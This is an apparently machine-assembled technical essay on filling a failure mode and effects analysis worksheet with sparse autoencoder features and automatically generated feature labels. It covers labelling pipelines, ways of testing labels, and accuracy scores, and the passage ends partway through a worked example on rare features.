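# Using automatically generated feature labels to fill a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) worksheet for a language model

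## What an FMEA worksheet asks for and what a dictionary feature is

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how the parts of a system can fail and what would happen if they did. An engineer lists the parts and the ways each one can fail, called failure modes, then traces each failure to its effect on the whole system and rates how bad that effect would be. The resulting worksheet has one row for each failure mode. Engineers keep these worksheets for aircraft, cars and medical products, and hospitals keep them for their procedures.

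A large language model, an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, has no list of parts. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a training procedure set, not an engineer. Researchers can train a simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Other language models can then write a short label for each feature. The features might therefore serve as the parts list of an FMEA, with the labels filling the worksheet's first columns. How well this works depends on what the worksheet requires of a part and what a feature is.

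### The procedure

The US armed forces first formalised FMEA in 1949, as Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, recount. Aerospace firms took it up in the 1960s, and Ford carried it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. A full public account of the method is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A and since withdrawn. Its eight steps run in this order:

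1. Define the system: its functions, the performance to expect of each item, and what counts as a failure.
2. Draw block diagrams that show how the items depend on one another.
3. Identify every potential failure mode and its effect on the item itself, on the system and on the mission.
4. Assign each failure mode a severity category according to its worst potential consequence.
5. Identify how an operator would notice the failure, and what would compensate for it.
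6. Identify design changes or other actions that would remove the failure or control the risk.
7. Identify what else those actions would affect.
8. Document the analysis, including the problems that design could not correct.

The 1980 standard excludes software. Its present-day international counterpart, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers hardware, software and human processes in any combination, so a language model is at least an admissible subject. (The C in FMECA stands for criticality: the longer version also ranks the failure modes, by severity and usually by likelihood.)

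The analyst defines failure in the first step of an FMEA. Every later step depends on this definition, because the analyst can't tell whether an item has failed without knowing what it should do. The Department of Defense requires the analyst to define failure as "performance parameters and allowable limits" for each output of the item. IEC also places defining each element's functions and performance standards before the search for failure modes.

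An analyst can build the list of items in two ways. The hardware approach starts from individual parts and works upward, which suits a system whose drawings identify each part uniquely. The functional approach starts from the outputs of the whole system and works down. The Department of Defense recommends the functional approach when the parts can't be uniquely identified or the system is too complex for any other approach. By that criterion, a language model calls for a functional analysis, and anyone who proposes to go feature by feature needs to justify doing so. The proposed justification is that the sparse autoencoder identifies the model's parts as a drawing would, or at least enough of them to be usable.

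### The columns

Younus and colleagues reproduce an example row for a car window motor from the 2019 joint handbook of AIAG and VDA, the American and German car industry associations. The item is the motor's commutation system, and its function is to carry current between pairs of coils. The failure mode is an angle deviation that sometimes makes the system connect the wrong coils. The cause is one level down, in a brush card body that bends where the carbon brush touches it. The effect is one level up, where the motor turns too slowly and with too little torque. The effect's severity is rated 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

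Barsalou points out that whether an event counts as a cause, mode or effect depends on which part of this chain the analyst is examining. The bent brush card, for example, would be a failure mode in a worksheet about brush cards. To separate the levels, the Department of Defense has the analyst record effects on the item itself (the local effect), on the next level up, and on the whole system (the end effect). The analyst then rates severity by the worst consequence, regardless of how likely it is.

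Car-industry worksheets add ratings for occurrence, which is how often the cause arises, and for detection, which is how well current controls would catch the failure in time. The last columns record the action to take. On the 1980 worksheet, the analyst describes the means of detection in words without scoring it, and leaves probability to a separate criticality analysis. Firms and agencies adapt the layout freely. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance, an example for a ship's ballast system combines failure mode and cause in one column.

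The Department of Defense gives analysts a checklist of typical conditions to help them find failure modes: an item may operate too early, fail to operate when it should, operate intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or produce degraded output. The checklist would suit almost anything that switches on and off, including a feature, as long as someone can say when it should be on.

### The risk priority number

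An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, and the team needs an order in which to deal with them. The traditional one comes from multiplying the three ratings into a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

Here S is severity, O is occurrence and D is detection, each usually rated from 1 to 10, so their product lies between 1 and 1,000. A high D means a low chance of catching the failure, as Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) explain in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*. Users of the ranking assume that a failure mode with a higher product carries a higher design risk, according to *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005).

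The assumption fails in a well-known way. Barsalou compares a failure with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 to one with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10. Both score 120. The first threatens life, though current controls would very probably catch it. The second is a flaw that customers would hardly notice and nobody checks for. The 2019 car-industry handbook therefore introduced Action Priority, a lookup table that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. It rates the first failure "high" and the second "low".

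Ciani and colleagues list further defects. The product can take only 12% of the whole-number values from 1 to 1,000, and the largest are far apart (1,000, then 900, then 810). When occurrence and detection are both 8, one extra point of severity raises the product by 64. A more basic problem is that the ratings are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings gives a number with no definite meaning. Adding the ratings, which the 2018 IEC standard also allows, closes the gaps, but then as many as 75 different combinations share one total. None of the simple formulas that Ciani and colleagues compared removed all the defects, and they conclude that the classical number is still suitable in many real cases.

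### What the method takes a component to be

FMEA assumes that the analyst can separate one item from the next, that each item has a specified function, and that the analyst can sensibly imagine one item failing while everything else works. The Department of Defense requires the analyst to treat each failure as the only one in the system, except when a failure would go unnoticed. A second failure could then combine with the first, so the analyst must look for such pairs. Barsalou still lists failures caused by several events at once as a weakness of the method. Younus and colleagues add unexpected interactions between subsystems, and warn that the entries become speculative for a new technology with no failure history.

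In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how well trained networks fit these assumptions in the road-vehicle safety standard, which mandates analyses such as FMEA. They concluded that the existing guidance on failure analysis applies to learned components, because any fault inside one results in a wrong output for some input, which is also how most software fails. This is reasonable when the network is one component of a larger system, but it leaves "wrong output for some input" as the only failure mode on the network's worksheet.

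Salay and colleagues were much more critical when they looked inside the component. The standard assumes that engineers specify a component fully and then check it against the specification, but a training set is only a collection of examples and is necessarily incomplete. Where a single network does the whole job from raw input to final output, they argue that the unit in the usual engineering sense "no longer exists". It may be possible to extract units with distinct functions from the trained network, but training produced that structure, and a slightly different training set could change it arbitrarily.

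They wrote this in 2017 about driving systems, years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a large language model, but it describes the present proposal rather exactly. The objection still applies. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders that features differ from one training run to the next. A worksheet built on features is therefore valid for, at most, one trained model and one trained autoencoder. An ordinary FMEA also needs updating when the design changes, but most of its rows still apply. If the autoencoder is retrained, the features that the old rows described might no longer exist.

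### From activations to features

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Information moves between layers mainly through the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it.

Single neurons, the individual units within a layer, make poor worksheet components because many of them respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. A row for such a neuron would need to list several functions. A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. These directions overlap slightly, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. If the hypothesis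 is right, the worksheet should list directions instead of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a way of searching for them. Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and the vocabulary comes from there: the "dictionary" is the whole set of features that one autoencoder has learned. Let x be the activation vector for one token. The encoder computes a strength for every feature i in the dictionary:

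fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. For a typical token nearly all the strengths come out at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the few features that remain:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a learned constant vector. In a common version, training adjusts all these quantities to make the following sum small, on average over a very large number of tokens:

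‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The other term grows when the autoencoder uses many features or uses them strongly. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser description. Some newer autoencoders replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

Nothing in these formulas requires a feature to have a meaning that a person can name. Researchers have found that many features in trained models do respond to something nameable, but this may hold for one feature and not for its neighbour. The reconstruction is also never perfect. The model computes with the difference x − x̂ too, and no feature accounts for it. The Department of Defense requires an FMEA to list the items that the analysis left out, with a reason for each, and a feature-based worksheet should put the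 reconstruction error first on that list.

A feature therefore has a reading side, which detects a pattern, and a writing side, which adds a direction to what later layers receive. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, which presents interpretability tools for Google's open Gemma models, illustrates the reading side with the sentence "I like cats", which sets off a particular feature. Because the decoder is a plain sum, a researcher can set one feature's strength to zero, or force it to a high value, and let the model continue from the altered vector. This is the closest equivalent in a language model to removing one part from a machine and observing the effect.

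### How large the dictionaries are

The designer of an autoencoder chooses how many features it has. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) reports work that the AI company Anthropic first published in 2024. Its largest dictionary had 34 million features and covered only the residual stream at the middle layer of one model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

Open dictionaries are smaller but far more numerous. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes autoencoders for every layer and sub-layer of the Gemma 3 models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries commonly have 16,384, 65,536 or 262,144 features. In the 262,144-feature dictionaries that suit most uses, about 30 to 60 features are active on a given token, or roughly one in five thousand.

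An FMEA with hundreds of rows already needs a way to prioritize them. The smallest of these dictionaries would supply more than sixteen thousand items for a single layer, before anyone had written a failure mode.

### Which columns a feature can fill

The function column of an FMEA worksheet states what an item should do, whereas a feature label describes what a feature has been seen to do. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) illustrated its announcement of Gemma Scope 2 with a feature labelled "Online scams and fraudulent emails". The highlighted text fragments, on which the feature is active, include "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam". The label fits both, although the first phrase belongs to fraud and the second to advice against it. Nobody specified what the feature should do, so we can't look up whether it is working properly when it responds to the advice. Someone has to decide that,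 perhaps by specifying that the model's refusals should depend on the scam and not on the warning, before the failure mode column can be filled in.

An occurrence rating measures how often a failure happens. An analyst can easily count how often a feature is active, but this doesn't show how often it fails, just as a brake light that comes on a hundred times a day isn't necessarily faulty. To rate occurrence, the analyst would need to know how often the feature is active when it should not be, or inactive when it should be active, which again requires a stated function.

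The closest published work appears to be an FMEA of a workflow that contains a model, rather than of the model itself. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) begin by showing why test scores are not enough. They trained a network to outline the liver in CT scans, and it did well on held-out images, but a barely visible change to a scan was enough to spoil the outline. They then applied a risk method from radiation oncology, which combines a process map with FMEA and fault trees, to a generic imaging workflow that includes such a model. They defend using the workflow's steps as the items of analysis by comparison with proton therapy, where the accelerator has almost countless parts that may fail at any time and clinics manage the risk through the process around it. They also think a strict demand for interpretable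 models might be too restrictive.

The approach they argue for is a serious alternative to examining the model's internals. The case for examining them rests on the hope that a list of internal features would reveal failures that no one thought to look for from outside. An FMEA with dictionary features as its items is still untested as a whole, and the evidence for and against it concerns its separate steps. The table lists what each worksheet column would have to draw on.

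| Worksheet column | What could fill it for a feature | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The label, with the model, layer, dictionary and feature number | The feature may not be a separable component |
| Function | The label for what the feature responds to; human judgment for what it should respond to | No specification exists |
| Failure mode | Human judgment, working from the label and from text where the feature is active | Depends on the stated function |
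| Cause | Nothing at present | The cause lies in the training data and the training process, and no routine method leads back to it from a feature |
| Local effect | An intervention, read off the model's later activations or its next-token predictions | Other features may compensate or change along with it |
| System effect | An intervention, read off the model's full replies, with human judgment of what the change amounts to | The result holds for the prompts in the test |
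| Severity | Human judgment | Depends on where and for whom the model is at work |
| Occurrence | Nothing at present | Activation frequency is a rate of use and not of failure |
| Detection | Human judgment of the existing controls, which may include a monitor on the feature itself | A monitor inherits any error in the label |
| Action | Human judgment; a lasting intervention on the feature is one candidate | The action may have side effects, which need an analysis of their own |

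## Generating a label for every feature

In 2023, Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages of text on which a single GPT-2 neuron was active, and asked it to describe briefly what the passages had in common. Researchers now do the same with the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that labels every feature of an autoencoder this way, and tried it on Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

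### The pipeline, step by step

Paulo and colleagues first ran the model over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large body of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens. They stored the strength of every active feature on every token, which comes to several hundred million values for one layer.

For each feature, they then drew 40 examples from the store, each a run of 32 tokens with the feature active somewhere in it. They put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed after the text how strongly the feature was active on each. They then passed all the examples to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and asked it to describe the common pattern briefly.

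Paulo and colleagues illustrate the process with one feature. It was inactive on fragments such as "frozen pizzas, snacks" and "kindergarten, first, second", so these were discarded. It was active on "will return to about its", "will contractively return", "and a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's label describes the feature as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often indicating a return, a reversal, or a shift in position, state or context.

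All five fragments are about going back, but the label puts this after a much wider class that would also cover "walked into the room". An analyst who copied only the first half of the label into the function column would list the feature as a movement detector, and might then record a failure each time it stayed inactive on "walked into". The second half is closer to a usable function. Analysts need the examples to choose between the two halves, so each row should keep its examples along with its label.

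The explainer's instructions require it to end every answer with a label and not to list alternative interpretations, so a feature that responds to two unrelated things, or to nothing in particular, still gets one label that looks like all the others. The explainer may also skip examples it finds uninformative, but an odd example may be the first sign of a failure mode. Testing the label on new text, a separate step, catches some of these problems.

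### Which examples the explainer sees

A feature's strength can be barely above zero on one token and very high on another, so the 40 examples can be chosen from different parts of that range. Choosing the strongest gives short, specific labels. For one feature in layer 8 of a Gemma dictionary with 131,072 features, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect one thing from another. When Paulo and colleagues sampled across the whole range, the broader label covered words for separation in space or time, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television series.

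The wider label is less elegant but more accurate. Paulo and colleagues gave each label to a scorer, a language model that used only the label to judge whether the feature was active in each passage. The scorer was right 93% of the time with the wider label and 74% with the narrower one, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Sampling the whole range had the opposite result for a feature in layer 32. When shown the strongest examples, the explainer labelled the feature as descriptions of food, often leftovers, and of people eating, serving or storing it. When shown examples from the whole range, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which is true of most English text. The scorer's accuracy fell from 89% with the first label to 54% with the second.

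These gains and losses nearly cancel over a test set of more than 500 features, where the median accuracy was 0.72 with the strongest examples and 0.74 with an even spread. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, tested an earlier version on GPT-2 and found that labels from the strongest examples did worse. The small difference in medians is a poor guide to which method will work better for any single row.

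An analyst could run the explainer twice, once on the strongest examples and once on examples from across the activation range, and keep both labels. If the buffer feature's function is to detect separation, its activation on "Buffy" is a candidate failure mode because the feature should not be active there. Neither label is enough to identify this failure, because the narrow one leaves out "Buffy" and the wide one treats it as part of the function. Comparing the labels would only produce candidates, since a weak activation may not affect what the model writes.

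### Longer windows, more examples, larger explainers

The pipeline cuts the text twice, and each cut affects a different kind of feature. The model reads only 256 tokens at a time, so a feature that needs more context never becomes active. The explainer then receives only 32 tokens per example. A feature that depends on something 100 tokens earlier does become active, but the text that activated it is outside the example, so the explainer describes whatever the nearby words have in common.

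Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long context, and they left those features for later work. They varied the length of the examples and found little change in the scores, but this isn't very reassuring. A median over some 500 features would barely change if a small group of long-context features had the wrong labels. For a chat assistant, that group could include features that track an instruction from the start of a long conversation.

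More examples help a little. Going from 10 to 40 raised the median accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74, and going to 60 brought nothing further. A larger explainer also helps up to a point:

| Who wrote the labels | Median accuracy of the scorer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 |
| A person (100 features only) | 0.74 |

Having the explainer reason step by step before answering barely changed the scores and slowed labeling considerably. In EleutherAI's 2024 trials, the reasoning made the labels vaguer because the explainer focused on irrelevant details.

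These explainers are from 2024, and current models are far stronger. But a person did no better than the 70B model on this test, which suggests that the evidence limits the results more than the explainer does. EleutherAI points out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to people, since a person writing a label isn't trying to maximise a scorer's accuracy.

### Features with too little evidence

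For many features, the explainer has few or no activating examples. In the 131,072-feature Gemma dictionaries, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of the features in a layer (about 20,000) were never active in the 10 million tokens. Including those, 30% (about 39,000) were active no more than 200 times. In the smaller dictionaries of about 16,000 features for the same model, around 10% were active fewer than 200 times. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionaries learned more features specific to their training data.

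The share of silent features depended heavily on the text sample. When the model read 1,024 tokens at a time, as it did during the autoencoder's training, the silent share fell from 15% to 5%. With text from the Pile, another large collection that more closely matches the training data, it fell to 1% even at 256 tokens, and the share of features active fewer than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%. A feature is therefore silent only relative to a particular sample. If a team labels features using general web text and then deploys the model in a hospital, for example, some features listed as silent in its worksheet will become active in use.

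It would be a mistake to drop these rows as harmless. FMEA rates severity regardless of likelihood, and a feature for an obscure poison would be rare in web text for the same reason that people rarely write about the poison. A row for a silent feature can contain the following:

| Worksheet column | Entry for a silent feature |
|---|---|
| Item | Model, layer, dictionary and feature number, without a label |
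| Function | "Not determined", with the text source, the number of tokens, the window length and the count of activations |
| Failure mode | Blank, since no function is available to fail |
| Local effect | The words that the feature's direction makes more likely, marked as unconfirmed |
| Severity | "Unknown", which is not the same as low |
| Occurrence | Blank, as for any other feature |
| Action | A new search with longer windows and with text from the intended use |

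For a rare feature, the analyst can add the few examples that exist, along with a provisional label if the examples are consistent. If the team then leaves these features out of the analysis, they belong on the worksheet's list of excluded items, next to the reconstruction error.

### Labels from the effect on the output

The local effect entry can be filled in because a feature's direction exists whether or not any text activates the feature. This direction makes some next words more likely than others, and for some features those words are far easier to describe than the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Gemma that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though its inputs show no simple pattern. EleutherAI found a similar feature in a small model called Pythia. The explainer picked out only assorted function words and punctuation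 until it also received a list of the words the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself".

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two labelling methods from this idea. The cheaper one, vocabulary projection, needs a single matrix multiplication:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The result w shows which tokens' scores the feature raises or lowers, and the explainer writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, token change, sets the feature to a high strength while the model reads 32 short random prompts, and gives the explainer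 the tokens whose scores changed most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones on thousands of features, using two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, a judge model received three sets of generated text, only one of which was produced with the feature's activation artificially increased, and had to pick the set that matched the label.

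Ordinary labels did better on the input test, and output-based labels generally did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15% to 30%. Combining the methods worked best, and on Gemma 2 the combined labels beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. But even the best labels led the judge to the right text on the output test only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream and 45% to 50% for features in the layers' MLP blocks, compared with 33% for guessing.

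A feature's input and output labels often describe different things. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war. Both descriptions are needed to understand its role in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the labels of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features, complementary for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the other 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. A worksheet should keep the two labels separate, because the input label belongs with the feature's function and the output label belongs with its effect.

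Output-based labels have limits too. They can describe only what tokens in the vocabulary can express, so they miss a feature that tracks position in the text. Vocabulary projection is also weaker in early layers, where much of the model's computation happens later.

Output-based descriptions can help fill the rows for features with no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that were listed as dead on Neuronpedia, a website with labels and example texts for open dictionaries. They used the descriptions to write up to 1,600 prompts per feature, and these activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP blocks. For 73% of the features that activated, a start-of-text marker and one word were enough. Many features listed as dead can therefore activate, but a single word after a start marker is hardly normal use.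 The worksheet should record the successful prompt as a lead for finding realistic text.

### Labels that have to survive a test

An explainer given only examples where a feature is active has no evidence of when the feature is inactive. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" is too broad, but a check against random text would rarely reveal this, because few random passages contain the word. A sentence like "She waited at the bus stop" would reveal the error, because it contains the word but the feature is inactive.

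Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, systematically search for sentences that don't activate a feature but are similar to those that do. This similarity makes them more effective at refuting a label that is too broad. The resulting pairs of active and inactive sentences also help an FMEA reviewer, since they show the boundary that a failure mode would cross.

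In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the language model that explains a feature also writes tests for its explanations. It reads the 10 examples that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations, at least one of them about what should not activate the feature. It then writes a sentence to test each explanation, runs it through the model under study, and measures how strongly the feature activates. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations, so a feature that responds to two things can have a two-part label.

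The process corrected a Neuronpedia label for a feature in the open model Qwen3-4B. The existing label described English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature was active on "can't" and inactive on "won't" and "don't". With the old label in the function column, an analyst who tried "won't" would have recorded that the feature fails to operate when it should, even though the error was in the label.

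Han and colleagues compared their labels with single-pass labels on 120 features, 10 from each of four layers in three open models. GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels. They then had a model write new sentences from each label, and counted a sentence as a success if it activated the feature above half of its highest known strength. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate was 0.30 with the single-pass labels and 0.59 with theirs. The correlation between the feature's true strengths and those a model predicted from the label rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

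The larger gain should be given less weight because the success rate tests what the agent already practises while it works, which is writing a sentence and checking whether the feature responds. The result for the single-pass labels may be more important. Even with GPT-5 as the explainer, seven in ten sentences written from those labels failed to activate the feature strongly, which again suggests that a better explainer doesn't make up for missing evidence.

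The tested labels are also harder to read. One describes a detector of word endings in "m", with a "vowel+m hierarchy" and occasional "spillover". Each turn of the agent's loop uses about 26,500 tokens, compared with roughly 1,000 for a whole single-pass label in EleutherAI's 2024 count. A team could sensibly run the agent only on the rows that already look serious and use single-pass labels for the rest.

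### Labels read from the direction alone

The newest approach uses no examples after training. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's direction to a language model's activations at one layer and have the model complete a fixed sentence that begins "The target concept is". They trained the layers after that one on up to 48,000 features with existing labels from Neuronpedia. The trained model then labels a new feature in a few words, using only the feature's direction.

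On features outside the training set, the best version agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Without the training, agreement was below 3%. Small models did much worse, and no version built on a 1-billion-parameter model got above 36%. The trained model also reached 57% to 66% agreement on a dictionary it had never seen, from the same layer of the same model. A team that retrains its autoencoder could therefore at least label the new worksheet rows quickly.

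Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a reference label does not show that a new label is accurate. The judge counted a label as agreeing if it was broader or narrower than the reference, or directly associated with it. The references came from examples where the feature was strongly active, so the trained model may have learned their errors. In a few cases, its labels were better than the references. For a feature that is active only on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label is "forever".

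The scored test sets also contain only features that already had a clear pattern and a good label, and a check by Meng and colleagues suggests that such features are a minority. They inspected 200 random features by hand from a 262,144-feature Gemma Scope 2 dictionary at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the examples that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the existing label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

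This is one layer of one dictionary, and people who judged the examples less strictly might have found more patterns. But at this rate, about 230,000 of the dictionary's 262,144 rows would start with a label that is wrong or has no pattern behind it, and a reviewer couldn't tell which rows from the labels alone. Generating labels from the feature's direction doesn't fix this and may make it harder to notice. A reviewer who sees 12 unrelated examples can tell that there may be no pattern to label, but Meng and colleagues' model returns only a short phrase. Its training set left out features without a clear pattern, so it wasn't trained to report when a feature has none.

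## Scoring the labels for accuracy

A label belongs on the worksheet only if it predicts where its feature is active. To test this, researchers have a scorer use the label to predict the feature's activity on new text, then compare those predictions with the recorded activations. This gives each label a score and takes little enough compute to run on a whole dictionary. A reviewer with 200,000 labels can reasonably keep the high-scoring ones and discard the rest only if the score measures how well a label predicts its feature's activity.

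### Five scores

The oldest score is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for GPT-2 neurons. The scorer uses the label to predict how strongly the feature is active on each token of some test passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the feature's true strength on a token, p is the predicted strength, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over every token of every test passage. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The test passages are usually those where the feature is most active, plus some random ones.

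Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a classifier instead. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the most important thing to predict is whether it is active at all. They use four scores of this kind. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages, five at a time, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. The accuracies quoted for their labels so far are detection scores. In fuzzing, the pipeline marks either the active tokens or other tokens in each passage, and the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label.

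The other two scores need no yes-or-no answers. For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the similarity of the two vectors serves as the prediction. For surprisal, a language model computes how much more probable a passage x becomes when it follows the label than when it follows a stock phrase, "Various unrelated sentences":

V(x) = log p(x | label) − log p(x | stock phrase)

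A good label should give passages where the feature is active a higher V than the rest.

Yes-or-no answers are often summarised as balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of active passages judged active + share of inactive passages judged inactive)

EleutherAI used this formula because its test sets had 50 active and 20 inactive passages per feature. A scorer that always answered "active" would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. For embedding and surprisal, the usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a random active passage gets a higher value than a random inactive one. Guessing also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

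The term "detection score" can refer to different statistics. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports plain accuracy, while *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1, which combines the share of active passages found with the share of positive answers that are correct. Readers therefore can't compare a detection score of 0.8 in one paper with 0.8 in another without checking the formula.

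### Which errors each score catches

A label can be too broad or too narrow. It can also be right about the kind of passage but wrong about the token, or the reverse. No single score detects all of these errors.

| Score | Errors it tends to catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The wrong token in the right passage | A label that is too broad |
| Detection | The wrong kind of passage, or a label too narrow to cover the active ones | The wrong token, and excess breadth if the inactive passages are random |
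| Fuzzing | The wrong kind of token | The wrong surroundings for the right token |
| Embedding | The wrong subject | Errors about grammar or exact wording |
| Surprisal | A label unrelated to the active text | Hard to say, since this score agrees least with the others |

Paulo and colleagues give examples of labels that score well by one method and badly by another. One label, describing verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because almost any passage contains a verb of that kind. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address activated the feature.

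The embedding score can also be too harsh. A label about conjunctions and words for addition scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in several sentences. It scored only 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence containing "plus" isn't similar in subject to a description of conjunctions. A label about verbs and prepositions of movement had the opposite result, with 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation.

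Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.15 for surprisal. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. Detection and fuzzing are a sensible minimum for a worksheet, since a reviewer needs to know which texts involve the feature and which words in them activate it.

Another weakness of fuzzing is that, in EleutherAI's 2024 trials, the scorer recognised correctly marked passages but rejected almost none of the wrongly marked ones. The wrong marks were on random tokens, so they should have been easy to spot.

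In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. Even the most confident labels had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the named concept in the model's computation.

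### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgment. People rated how well 81 labels fitted passages of text, 700 passages in all and at least five per label, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a label that describes the activation of the tokens. The rank correlations with the average human rating were:

| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
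|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Fuzzing, simulation and detection therefore rank labels roughly as people do, but with many exceptions. The human ratings are also a limited standard. A label that is far too broad still fits every passage where its feature is active, so someone who judges only fit has no reason to mark it down.

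*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a better test for people. Three annotators each read the labels of 50 features and, for each label, chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated the feature. They chose correctly for an average of 43.67 features with the paper's labels and 31.67 with labels from another method, Activation Oracles. Guessing would give 25. The test is small, but it needs no special training, and it shows whether a label is useful to the people who will read the worksheet.

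### Rare features

Test sets for scoring contain a far higher share of active passages than ordinary text does. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, although they estimate that active passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. A label can score very well on such a set and still be wrong about nearly every passage it picks out in ordinary use.

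Suppose a feature is active in 1 passage in 10,000. A scorer using its label recognises 90% of the active passages (its sensitivity) and wrongly accepts 5% of the inactive ones (its false-positive rate). The balanced accuracy is ½ (0.90 + 0.95) = 0.925, which looks excellent. In a million ordinary passages, the numbers are:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 100 | 999,900 |
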